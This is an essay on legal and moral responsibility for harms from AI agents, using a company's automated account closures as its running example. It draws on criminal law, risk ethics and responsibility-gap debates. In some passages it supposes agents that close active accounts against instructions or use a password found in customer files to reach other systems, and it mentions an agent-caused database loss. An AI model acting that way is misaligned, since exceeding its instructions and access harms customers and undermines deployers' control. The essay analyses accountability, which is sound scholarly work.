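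*Woollin* and the doctrine of double effect can give different answers about the same act. A pilot who bombs a military target, certain that civilians will die, does not intend their deaths under the doctrine, but a jury applying *Woollin* could find that he did, and he would then need a justification. English judges have also described the rule differently. Lord Steyn wrote that a result foreseen as virtually certain "is an intended result", whereas the Supreme Court in *Jogee* treated foresight as evidence of intention. The Model Penal Code avoids the difficulty by making knowledge a separate degree of fault. Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) treats knowledge in this sense as roughly equivalent to "oblique intent", the lawyers' term for foreseeing a side effect as almost certain. The meaning of intention will probably stay important in England, where the Law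 Commission proposed in June 2026 to replace murder and manslaughter with three offenses: first-degree murder, second-degree murder and manslaughter.

The company was practically certain that its closures would destroy records some owner needed, but not that they would destroy this owner's. The judges in *Woollin* did not have to decide which certainty matters, because only one child was at risk.

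Duff distinguishes *intending* a result from bringing it about *intentionally*, a difference that the word "intention" tends to obscure. People intend a result when they act in order to bring it about, and their action fails if it does not occur. The results they bring about intentionally also include expected side effects for which we hold them fully responsible. A company that has counted earlier complaints and keeps deleting records without warnings may truthfully say that it never intended to destroy needed ones, but this does not rebut the charge that it destroyed them intentionally.

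Precautions can affect whether a foreseen harm counts as intentional. Duff describes a terrorist who plants a bomb and phones in a warning. She wants an explosion without deaths if possible, so deaths would be a partial failure of her plan. He thinks that whether she kills intentionally depends on how serious the harm is, what kind of act caused it and whether her precautions were adequate. By the same reasoning, a company could describe a lost file as a failure of its safeguards if it had sent clear warnings and kept backups for 90 days, but hardly if it had only included one line in its terms of service.

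Duff contrasts two accounts of why these distinctions matter. On the first, harm is a bad event, such as a death, and people are culpable to the extent that they knew it would happen and could have prevented it. Intending a harm is then no worse than knowingly causing it. On the second, the central wrong is an attack, meaning an action aimed at harming someone, so a murder victim suffers something that a person who dies of natural causes does not. Someone who knowingly harms others as a side effect shows indifference to them, which Duff says can be just as blameworthy as an attack. The manager who lets the agent keep driving customers away is attacking their interests, while the company that ignores complaints about lost records is indifferent to its customers. The company may be no less to blame, particularly if the records were worth far more than a prompt refund.

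### Whether intention can make an act wrong

Some philosophers think the doctrine confuses whether an act is permissible with whether the person reasoned well in choosing it. Judith Jarvis Thomson, in her 1991 article "Self-Defense", imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory near a children's hospital. She argued that it would be odd to tell him the answer depends on his intentions, because he should be thinking about the factory and the hospital rather than examining his own mind. T. M. Scanlon argued in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that a bad intention can show what is wrong with someone's reasoning but does not in itself make a permissible act impermissible.

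This seems right about spite. Suppose two managers approve the same closures, with the same warnings and backups, and one of them privately enjoys the thought of customers losing their files. She is a worse person, but it is hard to see why her approval should be forbidden if her colleague's is allowed.

Defenders of the doctrine can reply that Thomson's pilot is choosing a plan, and that he can check whether the plan relies on killing the children without examining his feelings. This reply suits approvals particularly well, since a deployer often writes the plan down. Foot also noted that a person's aim affects what he does when things go differently. If a man in the path of a runaway tram saves himself by clinging to the wall, the driver does not get off and kill him with a crowbar. But a judge who needs an innocent man dead to calm a riot has to find another way to kill him if the hanging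 fails. Foot did not think this rescued the doctrine, because it shows only that intended harms are more certain to happen. She came to explain such cases by the difference between a duty not to injure people and a weaker duty to help them.

Foot's observation matters more when an agent carries out the plan, because the deployer's aim then guides thousands of later choices. An agent trying to free storage has no reason to pursue an owner who kept copies elsewhere, but one trying to get rid of customers has a reason to treat the patient ones even worse. Thomson could agree and say the second approval is wrong because of what the agent is likely to do. The two sides would then disagree only about cases like the two managers, where the instructions, precautions and likely results are the same. Someone deciding whether to approve a class can therefore mostly follow Thomson and look at what will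 happen to people, but someone assigning blame afterwards still needs to know what the deployer intended, which Scanlon would not dispute.

### Attempts to program the doctrine

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, translated the conditions into formal logic so that software could check them. Their program could guide a new system's choices or check those of an existing one. An action passes if it is not forbidden, if the agent intends at least one good effect and no bad ones, if no bad effect is a means to a good one, and if the total benefit exceeds a threshold γ:

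Σ from y = t+1 to H of [ Σ μ(f, y) over the facts the action starts − Σ μ(f, y) over the facts it ends ] > γ

Here t is the time of the action, μ(f, y) is the value of fact f at time y, and H is the last moment that counts. When the agent closes an account, the fact "the owner has her records" stops being true, so its value is subtracted for every later moment up to H. If a company set H at three months, it would count very little of the loss when an owner lost files she needed for ten years.

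To decide whether a bad effect is a means, the program removes every statement that mentions the things involved in it and checks whether the good effect still follows. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that this definition is imperfect and becomes unintuitive when the two effects involve the same objects, as they do in the account closures. Without any statements about the owner's records, there are no files to delete and no space to free by deleting them, so the program would classify her loss as a means. It would classify the loss of a file she needed and the loss of one she had forgotten in the same way, provided that each loss counted as making her worse off.

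They left out a further condition, that the agent would rather not face the choice at all, because it was too hard to formalize. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (2019) describes an extended version that lets an agent use harm as a means if it knows that it alone will suffer. The survey *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) covers other attempts, including one that forbids any bad effect that leads to a good one.

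A rule of that kind caused an unexpected failure in a smart home. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) wanted the system to turn on the lights and evacuate people if a fire broke out in the dark. They gave people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. The total was positive, but people needed the lights to see their way out. Turning them on therefore counted as a bad effect used as the means to a good one, and the rule prevented the system from evacuating the house.

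Dennis and Fisher now lean toward treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of having the lights on, so the lights themselves would be harmless and their electricity use would be a side effect. This repair is sensible, but the explorers did the same thing when they separated blowing the man up from killing him. The programmers had to decide for themselves how finely to divide one event into several.

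*Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) warns that a narrow definition of intent can label unacceptable outcomes as unintended side effects. It adds a definition, closer to the criminal law, that covers foreseen outcomes. Applied to the account closures, such a definition might catch losses that a check for harm used as a means would miss. But the company would still have to tell the program what a customer's records are worth and how likely each closure is to destroy them.

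## Judging risks taken across a whole class

In the account-closing example, an hour of closures will almost certainly hurt nobody, but a year of them will probably destroy records that somebody needed. Criminal law has a test, called recklessness, for taking risks with other people's interests, but most of the cases behind it concern one dangerous act, such as lighting a fire. Someone judging the approval of a whole class of closures has to decide whether to apply the test to each closure or to all of them together.

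### The parts of recklessness

To prove recklessness under section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code, a prosecutor must show that the defendant consciously disregarded a "substantial and unjustifiable" risk. Disregarding it must also have been a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation.

The leading English case on awareness is *R v G* (2003). Two boys aged 11 and 12 lit newspapers behind a Co-op shop, threw them under a plastic bin and left, assuming the fire would go out. According to e-lawresources' *R v G & R* (2003), the fire spread to the shop and did more than £1 million of damage. Under the precedent of *Caldwell*, a jury could convict people who had given no thought to a risk that would have been obvious to an ordinary adult. The House of Lords overruled *Caldwell* and quashed the boys' convictions. Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution*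 reports the Lords' view that convicting people, especially children, for missing a risk that someone else would have noticed is "neither moral nor just". Defendants are now reckless about a result only if they are aware of a risk that it will occur and taking that risk is unreasonable in the circumstances known to them.

The English test does not require the risk to be substantial, which could matter to a company whose closures each carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm. Yet even a risk that small may count as substantial. A property manager who learned of a 1 in 10,000 chance that a ceiling would fall on tonight's audience would probably cancel the show. How large a risk must be depends on how bad the harm is and how easily one could avoid it. Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains a statute modeled on the Code, acknowledges that nobody can define precisely which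 risks a defendant may not ignore.

The same commentary quotes the Code's official reporter as saying that even a substantial risk need not be reckless if the person has a proper purpose, as when a surgeon performs a dangerous operation on a patient who has no safer chance. *Crime and Culpability*, a book by three American legal theorists, puts this weighing of risk against reasons at the center of all criminal fault. Its chapter *The Essence of Culpability* starts from recklessness and rebuilds the other degrees of fault around it. On that approach, culpability depends on how much risk people think they are imposing and whether their reasons are good enough, so even a small risk can be culpable if the reason for taking it is trivial.

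If a manager at the company thought that some customers might still want their files, she was aware of the risk. Her justification is the saving in storage, which is weak if a warning email would have preserved most of that saving and prevented most of the losses. This reasoning applies even if she had never heard of the owner who complained.

### Accepting a possible harm

German law has no separate category of recklessness. It treats such cases as either conscious negligence or the lowest form of intention, *dolus eventualis*. In both, the person realizes that a harm is possible. Under the BGH's formula, people who accept the harm, or at least reconcile themselves to it for the sake of their aim, act with intention. Those who seriously trust that it will not happen are only negligent, but a vague hope does not count as trust.

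People can accept a harm they would much rather avoid. In a case the BGH decided in 1955, two men planned to rob an acquaintance by choking him unconscious with a leather strap. They realized that this might kill him, so they tried to stun him with a sandbag instead. The sandbag burst, they went back to the strap, and he died. The court upheld their murder convictions because they had been willing to go ahead even if he died, although they did not want him to die.

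The distinction is hard to apply to risky driving. In 2016 two men raced through central Berlin, and one of them hit and killed a driver crossing on a green light. The BGH set aside the first murder convictions in 2018, partly because the trial court had not properly considered how far the racers had endangered themselves. Danger to the racers themselves can be evidence that they trusted there would be no crash. In 2020 the court still upheld a new murder conviction of the man whose car hit the victim. A manager who approves account closures cannot point to such evidence, because she will bear none of the losses.

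Whether the company trusted that no loss would occur or accepted the risk of one depends on the event in question. Before any particular closure, it could seriously trust that the owner would lose nothing important, and it would be right 9,999 times in 10,000. Once it knew that rate, it could hardly trust that a whole year would pass without a loss. If its budget includes money to compensate owners, it has plainly accepted that some losses will occur. A German court would still have to decide whether accepting an unknown number of losses amounts to intending this one, a question the usual formula does not cover. Under English or American law, the same attitude would normally be recklessness, so the German label "intention" does not mean that the company wanted anyone to lose records.

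### Failing to notice and refusing to look

A person can be negligent without being aware of the risk, but under the Code the failure to perceive it must be a gross deviation from reasonable care. Civil liability usually requires only a lack of reasonable care, so a company could owe compensation for a lapse too slight to be a crime.

*Recklessness*, a chapter on criminal fault, distinguishes failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would notice from noticing it and wrongly thinking it worth taking. The law treats the second mistake more severely, because people cannot escape a charge of recklessness merely by placing little value on other people's interests. A manager who says "we knew, but old files are never worth much" has admitted that she knew of the risk and is asking others to agree that the files were worth little.

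Failing to notice a risk can sometimes be just as revealing. Duff gives the example of a bridegroom who misses his wedding because he forgot about it. His bride would not accept that excuse, since a man who cared about the wedding would have remembered it. Similarly, a company that never considers what is in 20,000 people's accounts may have shown how little it cares about those people. After *R v G*, an English court could not call that recklessness unless the company was aware of the risk, but moral blame need not require awareness.

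Wilful blindness means avoiding knowledge on purpose. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a manufacturer copied a rival's deep fryer and asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The US Supreme Court held that a wilfully blind defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Suppose support staff tell the manager that former customers keep calling about lost files, and she orders them to stop logging the calls. She meets both requirements, whereas simply never asking would have been negligence.

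The Code's rule complicates class approvals. A person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless she actually believes that it does not exist. To know a result, she must be aware that it is practically certain. New Jersey's criminal code, as printed in Justia's *2022 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2022), draws the same distinction. Even a manager who refuses to look is not aware of a high probability that this owner needs the files, but she may well be aware of a high probability that somebody on the list does. Whether her refusal to look amounts to knowledge therefore depends on whether one judges the single account or the whole list.

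### How small risks add up

If each closure has a probability p of destroying needed records, and the closures are independent, then the chance that n closures destroy at least one owner's needed records is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.0001 and n = 20,000, the expected number of losses is np = 2, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%.

| Period | Closures | Expected losses | Chance of at least one |
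|---|---|---|---|
| One closure | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| One week | 385 | 0.04 | 4% |
| One month | 1,667 | 0.17 | 15% |
| One year | 20,000 | 2 | 86% |
| Three years | 60,000 | 6 | 99.8% |

If two losses are expected per year, there is about a 14% chance of none in a given year and the same chance of four or more. A manager who sees no losses in the first year may therefore have been lucky, and four losses in a year may occur without any change in the process.

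The 86% figure assumes that losses are independent, but the expected two losses a year does not depend on that assumption. Suppose the losses came from a single kind of error that hit 20 owners at once, on average once every ten years. The company would still destroy two owners' records a year on average, but about nine years in ten would have no losses. AI agents make such clusters more likely because the same model repeats the same misreading on every record of the same kind, whereas twenty clerks would make different mistakes.

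### Whether a predictable total is knowing harm

The company might know all this when it approves the closures. Over three years the chance of a loss is 99.8%, which surely counts as "practically certain". One could then argue that the company knowingly destroys records people need, which would make it only one step less culpable than a company that does so on purpose.

The American legal scholar Kenneth Simons examines this argument in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). He distinguishes individualized knowledge, which is awareness that one's act will harm a particular victim, from statistical knowledge, which is awareness that an activity or a series of acts will very probably harm someone. The owner of a large construction project can predict from experience that some workers will be seriously injured. If the owner takes proper precautions and builds anyway, few people would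 call the owner negligent, let alone say the owner knowingly injured anyone. But someone who carries on with a job knowing that it will crush a particular worker has done something close to murder, even though both people are practically certain that somebody will be hurt.

Simons defends the distinction, with qualifications, using two principles. The first is that merely adding acts or risks together should not change culpability. If the owner is justified in exposing each worker to each day's risk, the owner does not become a knowing wrongdoer by employing many workers for many days. The second is a stricter rule for people who knowingly concentrate a high risk of serious harm on one person or a small group. American tort law has a similar limit. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, courts should treat knowledge as intent only if the defendant was substantially certain of harming a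 particular victim, or someone in a small class of potential victims within a localized area.

There is a good argument for the first principle. Suppose 100 small firms each close 200 accounts a year, with the same 1 in 10,000 risk per account. Each firm has only a 2% chance a year of destroying anything important, so none of them does so knowingly, although together they cause the same two losses a year as the large company. If the firms merged and changed nothing else, it would be strange to say that their managers had gone from taking a small risk to knowingly harming people, because every customer would be treated exactly as before.

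The obvious reply is that the manager made one decision when she approved 20,000 closures, so perhaps we should judge her by what she expected that decision to do. The philosopher Derek Parfit warned in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) against ignoring tiny risks that are taken many times. If nuclear engineers ignored every one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophic fault, and each reactor had many components with such a risk, a catastrophe would happen fairly soon. Simons can accept this. Parfit's engineers are at fault for each component whose risk they could reasonably have reduced. Adding up the risks shows how much is at stake, but the engineers' fault is still carelessness, not knowingly causing a catastrophe.

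But scale can change what counts as reasonable. Suppose that a lost set of records costs its owner $5,000 on average, and that keeping deleted files for 90 days would cost any firm $3,000 a year and prevent most losses. A firm with 200 closures a year expects to cause $100 of losses, so it could reasonably decide not to keep the files. The company with 20,000 closures expects to cause $10,000 of losses, so the same decision would be unreasonable. Each customer faces the same risk at either firm, yet only the large company is at fault for not keeping the files. This is consistent with Simons's principle, because the fault comes from omitting a precaution that scale makes worthwhile and not merely from adding up the risks. But it means that nobody can decide whether a single closure was justified without knowing how many others the company planned.

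Under the first principle, the company that approved the closures does not knowingly harm the owner just because it expects two losses a year. It is reckless if it knows about the risk and skips cheap precautions, and may be blameless if it takes them. This may seem right only for harms of this size, since two deaths a year would need a much better justification than saving storage costs. The principle allows for this too, because a 1 in 10,000 risk of killing each customer would be unjustified even for the first closure.

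The second principle depends on how the risk is distributed. If each of 20,000 owners faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing something they need, the risk is about as dispersed as it could be. If all 20,000 accounts instead belong to branches of one hospital group, no single closure is more dangerous, but the group has an 86% chance of such a loss, and the company knows which client bears that risk. On Simons's stricter rule, the company would need a much stronger justification, or the client's agreement.

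A low average risk can include a few high ones. The two losses a year might come entirely from 20 accounts whose owners have died and whose families still use them, each with a 1 in 10 chance of containing something irreplaceable. A company that knows this and closes those 20 anyway is imposing a serious risk on a few families, which it could avoid by excluding their accounts from the approval. If it doesn't know, its risk remains statistical, which gives it a reason not to find out. Simons's stricter rule therefore works only alongside some rule against wilful blindness. AI strengthens the case for such a rule, because an agent that can read an account before deleting it can often tell with little effort whether it is one of the high-risk accounts.

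### One user's risk and a designer's risk

So far only the company's view of the risk has mattered. An AI agent often acts for a particular user while following a policy that its designer has set for everyone, and the user and designer may reasonably want it to treat the same risk differently. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, uses the term "moral proxy problem" for the question of whom the agent stands in for. Low-level agents, in her terms, are people who would otherwise have faced the individual choice, such as a car's driver. High-level agents, such as designers and regulators, can control many such choices at once.

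In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue center can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, but many human coordinators would choose the first. Thoma thinks this is neither irrational nor immoral. She finds the case for permitting that choice even clearer if the chance of saving three is only 34%, although the average is still slightly above one.

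Software designers usually program agents to be risk neutral, meaning they maximize the average result however widely the results vary. Such an agent would always go to the second accident. Risk neutrality looks much better if a designer has to settle 100 independent choices of this kind at once and in the same way. Choosing the first accident every time saves 100 people, while choosing the second saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Insisting on the safe option would give up about 50 lives to avoid a very small chance of saving fewer people.

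The argument is weaker when the two averages are close. With a 34% chance of saving three, 100 choices of the riskier option save 102 people on average, but there is roughly a 46% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma says that the number of repetitions must be large enough, and here a designer would need about 27,000 before the riskier policy had a 99% chance of doing better. A deployer with a few hundred instances may not be able to rely on the average.

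Her driving example involves risks closer to those of account closures. A self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing a pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Many drivers would stay in the lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 such situations, staying in the lane kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200. A regulator who adopted the drivers' preference would accept about 100 more deaths.

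Thoma points out that the situations are independent, so a cautious driver gains nothing from the designer's policy and has no reason to welcome it. In a coordination problem, by contrast, everyone would gain by following a common rule. In her view, designing for individual users respects reasonable disagreement about risk, perhaps through settings that users can change, but it will almost certainly produce worse total outcomes, and designers can object to being blamed for totals that result from respecting each user's caution. Designing for the total takes decisions away from the people who will live with the results. It also makes responsibility harder to share, because users can object to being blamed for a choice that only makes sense across thousands of cases.

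The company in the account-closing example is on the high-level side of this division. It approved all 20,000 closures and can see what they will do together, so it cannot judge the risk as a clerk would who closes one account and reasonably expects no harm. An agent that tidies one person's laptop is in a different position. If she would rather pay for more storage than run a 1 in 10,000 risk of losing her photographs, the agent should follow her preference, even if its developer has calculated that deletion is better on average for a million users.

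The high-level view is limited because it doesn't address how fairly a policy distributes its risks, a question Thoma deliberately sets aside. Suppose an agent sells people's used bicycles and can either accept £100 for each at once or hold out for an even chance of £300 or nothing. Holding out brings in £150 on average, which is what matters to a dealer who owns all the bicycles. But when each bicycle has a different owner, no owner receives the average, and about half get nothing. Likewise, the company can set two ruined archives against a year's savings in its accounts, but the owner who lost her records receives none of those savings. The company can add up the closures to see what it will probably do, but it still owes each owner a reason for exposing her to the risk.

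### How fault changes after the first complaint

A company's state of mind can change while its instruction to the agent stays the same. Suppose nobody there considered the risk when it approved the closures. When the first owner loses her records, the company is at most negligent. It could be called negligent because Twitter's abandoned plan had shown what dormant accounts may contain. The owner then complains. Once the responsible manager understands the complaint, the manager is aware of the risk, and if the closures are allowed to continue without a good reason, the company is reckless about the next loss. Its fault for the first loss does not change.

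The manager may be responsible for failing to stop the agent after the complaint, even though it was already running and she has done nothing since. Under the Model Penal Code, a failure to act can be a crime only if the law defining the offense says so or the person has a legal duty to act. But someone who creates a danger can acquire such a duty. In *R v Miller* (1983), a man sleeping in an empty house woke to find that his cigarette had set the mattress smoldering, moved to another room and went back to sleep. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson. He had started the fire by accident, but he had to do what he reasonably could once he knew about it. A manager who learns that her agent is destroying needed records is in much the same position, and she can usually stop it more easily than he could have put out the fire.

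Each further week of closures carries about a 4% chance of another loss, so it may be reasonable for her to spend a few days checking the complaint, particularly if it could be mistaken. Three months would carry about a 39% chance. Pausing uses only some storage space, so waiting that long to pause would be hard to justify.

A lack of complaints is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Only about half of the owners who lose records complain, so the company should expect one complaint a year, and there is a 37% chance of a year with none. If 10,000 closures have produced no complaints, the company can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a complaint rate above about 3 in 10,000, which still allows for six complaints a year and twice as many losses. A company that relies on complaints instead of reviewing its logs may not learn of harm for a long time, and how reasonable its ignorance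 is depends on how easily it could have checked.

### "No one could have predicted this instance"

Courts generally require only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, and they have long applied this rule to defendants who said they could not have foreseen the particular act or victim. Deployers often make the same defense, saying they could not have known that the agent would do this particular thing to this particular person. This is usually true, since people use agents so that they don't have to choose each action themselves.

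In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), postal workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole covered by a tent and surrounded by paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole and was severely burned in an explosion that nobody would have expected. The House of Lords held that the Post Office was liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though an explosion was not. The Court of Appeal reached the opposite result a year later in *Doughty v Turner*. A factory worker knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a vat of molten chemicals, and a minute or two later an unforeseen reaction threw the liquid over a man nearby. The employer argued that nobody could have known about the reaction, and won, although anyone could have foreseen that a falling cover might splash someone.

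The two cases are hard to reconcile, since both victims could describe their harm as burns from a known hazard. The result depends on how the kind of harm is described, much as whether someone intended an act depends on how the act is described. A broad description such as "harm to a customer" makes almost everything foreseeable, while a narrow one such as "the loss of this owner's tax records in March" makes almost nothing foreseeable.

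A better way to choose the description is to ask what made the conduct careless. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. In its example, a hunter hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. Giving her the gun was careless because she might shoot someone, so the hunter isn't liable for the broken toe. Deleting old accounts without warnings or backups is careless because owners may still need what is in them. The owner's loss of her records resulted from that risk, so the company can't defend itself by saying that it had never heard of her or didn't know what she kept there.

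The defense is better if the agent does a different kind of damage. Suppose the agent closes an account that turns out to supply the settings for a customer's home alarm, the alarm stops working, and burglars get in. The risk of lost files does not include a burglary unless the company knew that its accounts could control such devices. The result might be different if the agent reached the alarm company's systems with a password it had found in the customer's files. A deployer may be unable to predict what an agent will do with a found password, but ever since PocketOS lost its database that way, it has been public knowledge that an agent might use one.

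A deployer is not necessarily at fault because a kind of harm was foreseeable, since people may reasonably risk many harms that they foresee. A company that warned every owner, kept the files for 90 days and restored them on request might still destroy the records of someone who was in hospital throughout. The company could have foreseen that kind of loss, but its precautions would still be a good answer to her complaint.

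## Dividing responsibility among deployer, developer, user and AI

Choices by others besides the company also led to the loss of the owner's records. A developer trained the model, a supplier may have built the deletion tool, and an employee may have typed the instruction that started that day's closures. This employee is the user, the person who gives the agent a task. In a small firm, the user and the deployer may be the same person. Each of them can say that the AI closed her account and they did not. Some philosophers conclude that nobody may be responsible for such an act, and call this a responsibility gap.

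### The argument for a gap

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. Someone who burns down her house with a candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

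Machines that learn while in use upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since it left the factory. The argument can be set out in four steps:

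1. People are responsible for a machine's action only if they had enough control over it.
2. They have enough control only if they can predict what the machine will do.
3. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict the particular actions of a machine that keeps learning.
4. So neither of them is responsible for those actions.

Most of today's language models do not retrain themselves while in use, but the third step still holds in another form, because developers cannot predict everything that a model trained on a vast amount of text will do.

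Matthias makes two concessions in footnotes that are important for class approvals. He allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without advertising their dangers, but sets this aside as a different point. He also accepts that the elevators' performance can be predicted statistically, but replies that a figure such as 97% running close to their best is no guarantee against errors. He is right, but a company deciding whether to approve 20,000 closures only needs to know roughly how many will go wrong and how badly. If it approves the class knowing this, it has accepted that rate of error.

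Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues by elimination that there is a responsibility gap. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has its own reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks whom we should try when the aircraft does it.

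The programmers are hard to hold responsible if they warned the military that the aircraft might attack the wrong targets. A system that learns from experience will also make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer did not control the decision to bomb. The aircraft cannot be held responsible because nobody can punish it. Sparrow considers docking its wages, confining it or destroying it, but thinks none of these would be punishment unless the machine could suffer in a way that moved us as human suffering does. He believes that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and concludes that deploying such weapons would be unethical.

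The weakest step in Sparrow's argument is the one that clears the officer of responsibility. Sparrow accepts that officers who fire long-range artillery are responsible when a shell lands on the wrong people, because they took that risk in deciding to fire. He would say the same about an autonomous weapon if its autonomy meant only that it was sometimes unpredictable. For the officer not to be responsible, the weapon must also have some capacity to choose, so that orders influence its actions without determining them. Sparrow admits that the nature of this capacity "must remain somewhat mysterious".

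He supports the point with child soldiers, who make too many of their own decisions for their commanders to control them but are too young to be blamed. Yet most people would think a commander who sent children into a village bore some blame if they killed someone there. The commander is to blame for sending them, largely because of the deaths.

### Responsibility for the decision to deploy

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich defends a similar view based on a definition of control. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not occur in any of them without that order. Suppose a commander orders a weapon to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs a particular column. The commander did not control that bombing, because in similar situations the weapon would have attacked something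 else or nothing. But the commander did control whether people in the region faced the risk of attack.

Himmelreich compares this with a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two captives at random. The killer does not control which of them dies, but is obviously responsible. To show that a bad motive isn't necessary for responsibility, he describes a mountain rescue commander who sends rangers on a dangerous mission in which the injured climber and one ranger die. The commander must answer for the decision to take the risk, even if it was a good decision and nobody should blame her.

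On this view, commanders are responsible for imposing a risk but not, strictly, for the particular death that follows. Himmelreich thinks this captures most of what the families of the dead can reasonably demand, because the commander still has to justify the order to them and may still deserve blame, though the families may find it evasive. Other philosophers would hold the commander responsible for the death itself by tracing it to something the commander did control, as we hold a drunk driver responsible for a crash even if he could no longer steer when it happened.

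If the company orders a reliable agent to close every account with no login for 12 months, the owner's account closes. Without that order, it stays open. Under Himmelreich's definition, the company therefore controls the closure of her account, even though nobody there has heard of her. If the company instead orders the agent to close whichever accounts look abandoned, it controls only whether accounts like hers are at risk. So the argument that lack of control creates a responsibility gap fails for "every" approvals but has some force for "whichever" approvals.

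Himmelreich acknowledges that control is only part of responsibility, and he leaves open how improbable an outcome can be and still belong to the risk that the commander controlled. Negligence law offers a workable limit here too, since it restricts liability to harm that resulted from the risk that made the conduct careless.

### Whether ordinary blame is enough

Some philosophers deny that the technology creates any special problem. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that technology creates no responsibility gap to worry about. He disagrees with both the pessimists, who want to restrict AI because of the gap, and the optimists, who want to bridge it.

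Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, argues that a responsibility gap exists only if an autonomous system's autonomy is the reason nobody can fairly be blamed for what it did. He imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle that she can neither control nor predict, without trying to identify the risks, and it injures some bystanders. She is clearly to blame for her negligence, and would be more so if she had known of a high risk or wanted people to get hurt. Gaps can therefore arise only when the people involved took proper care. But careful people are usually blameless when ordinary machines cause harm too, so Königs challenges those who believe in gaps to say what conduct the machine's autonomy excuses.

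One sort of case may partly meet this challenge. Suppose the company has taken every reasonable precaution, and its agent starts closing large active accounts because that frees more storage. If a clerk had done this against instructions, the clerk would be to blame and the company might not be. The company is no more at fault when an AI agent does it, so there may be no one to blame. This is because the company has replaced a person who could be blamed with an agent that cannot be, not because the agent's autonomy excuses anyone.

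Whether this counts as a gap depends on the definition. It does under Himmelreich's, where the test is whether a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. Königs objects that the answer depends on unspecified details about the imagined human. In practice, such cases are probably less common than they seem. A clerk's conscience and fear of dismissal are safeguards, and a company that replaces the clerk with an AI has to find substitutes for them before it can claim to have taken every reasonable precaution.

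### Taking responsibility without being at fault

When nobody is to blame for a harm, someone might still take responsibility for it. In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener (2022) asks whether people can make themselves responsible by saying so, much as they can give permission by consenting. He argues that military commanders can make themselves answerable for harm their autonomous weapons cause, either beforehand or after it has happened. But he rejects a proposal that they should accept liability to blame and punishment for any such harm in advance.

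It is better for a manager to volunteer to be answerable for an agent's actions than to accept all blame for them. She can promise to investigate, explain and apologize, which gives the owner of the lost records someone to talk to. Signing a statement that accepts all blame would not make her careless, and it might protect colleagues who were.

Kiener later argues, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), that people often owe such an answer whether or not they volunteer. They owe it if they caused a harm and had an obligation to guard against harms of that type. His main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. If the driver shrugged and called it bad luck, he would be treating the child's family with contempt. Kiener thinks the family may demand that he acknowledge his part, describe what happened and assure them that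 he took care.

Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason does not disappear when we fail to act on it. Parents who promised their children a day at the beach but could not take them should go the next day or, failing that, make it up to them. In the same way, the driver's obligation to avoid hitting people becomes an obligation to do the next best thing for the family.

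This is controversial, and Kiener offers it as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof. The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that the driver is not answerable because the accident does not reflect his judgment. For Shoemaker, a harm reflects people's judgment if they still endorse their reasons afterwards, or if it makes sense for them to change how they decide. The lorry driver has no reason to do either, but a company that approved a class of closures almost always does. After the owner complains, the company must either stand by the policy as justified despite the harm or revise it. Someone who rejects strict answerability for the driver can therefore still think the company owes the owner an answer.

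Kiener expects AI to produce too many answerable people rather than too few. In one of his examples, Carol writes software that speeds up a car when its sensors detect clear road, and Dan fits fuel-efficient tires that grip badly on wet surfaces. One day the sensors misread a brief clearing in the fog, and the car accelerates, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tires would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan must each answer for the whole crash, because it cannot be divided into her part and his. He quotes Michael Zimmerman's remark that responsibility is not "to be cut up, like a pie", so a person can be fully responsible even when others are too. Contributing less may weaken a person's obligation to explain but does not remove it.

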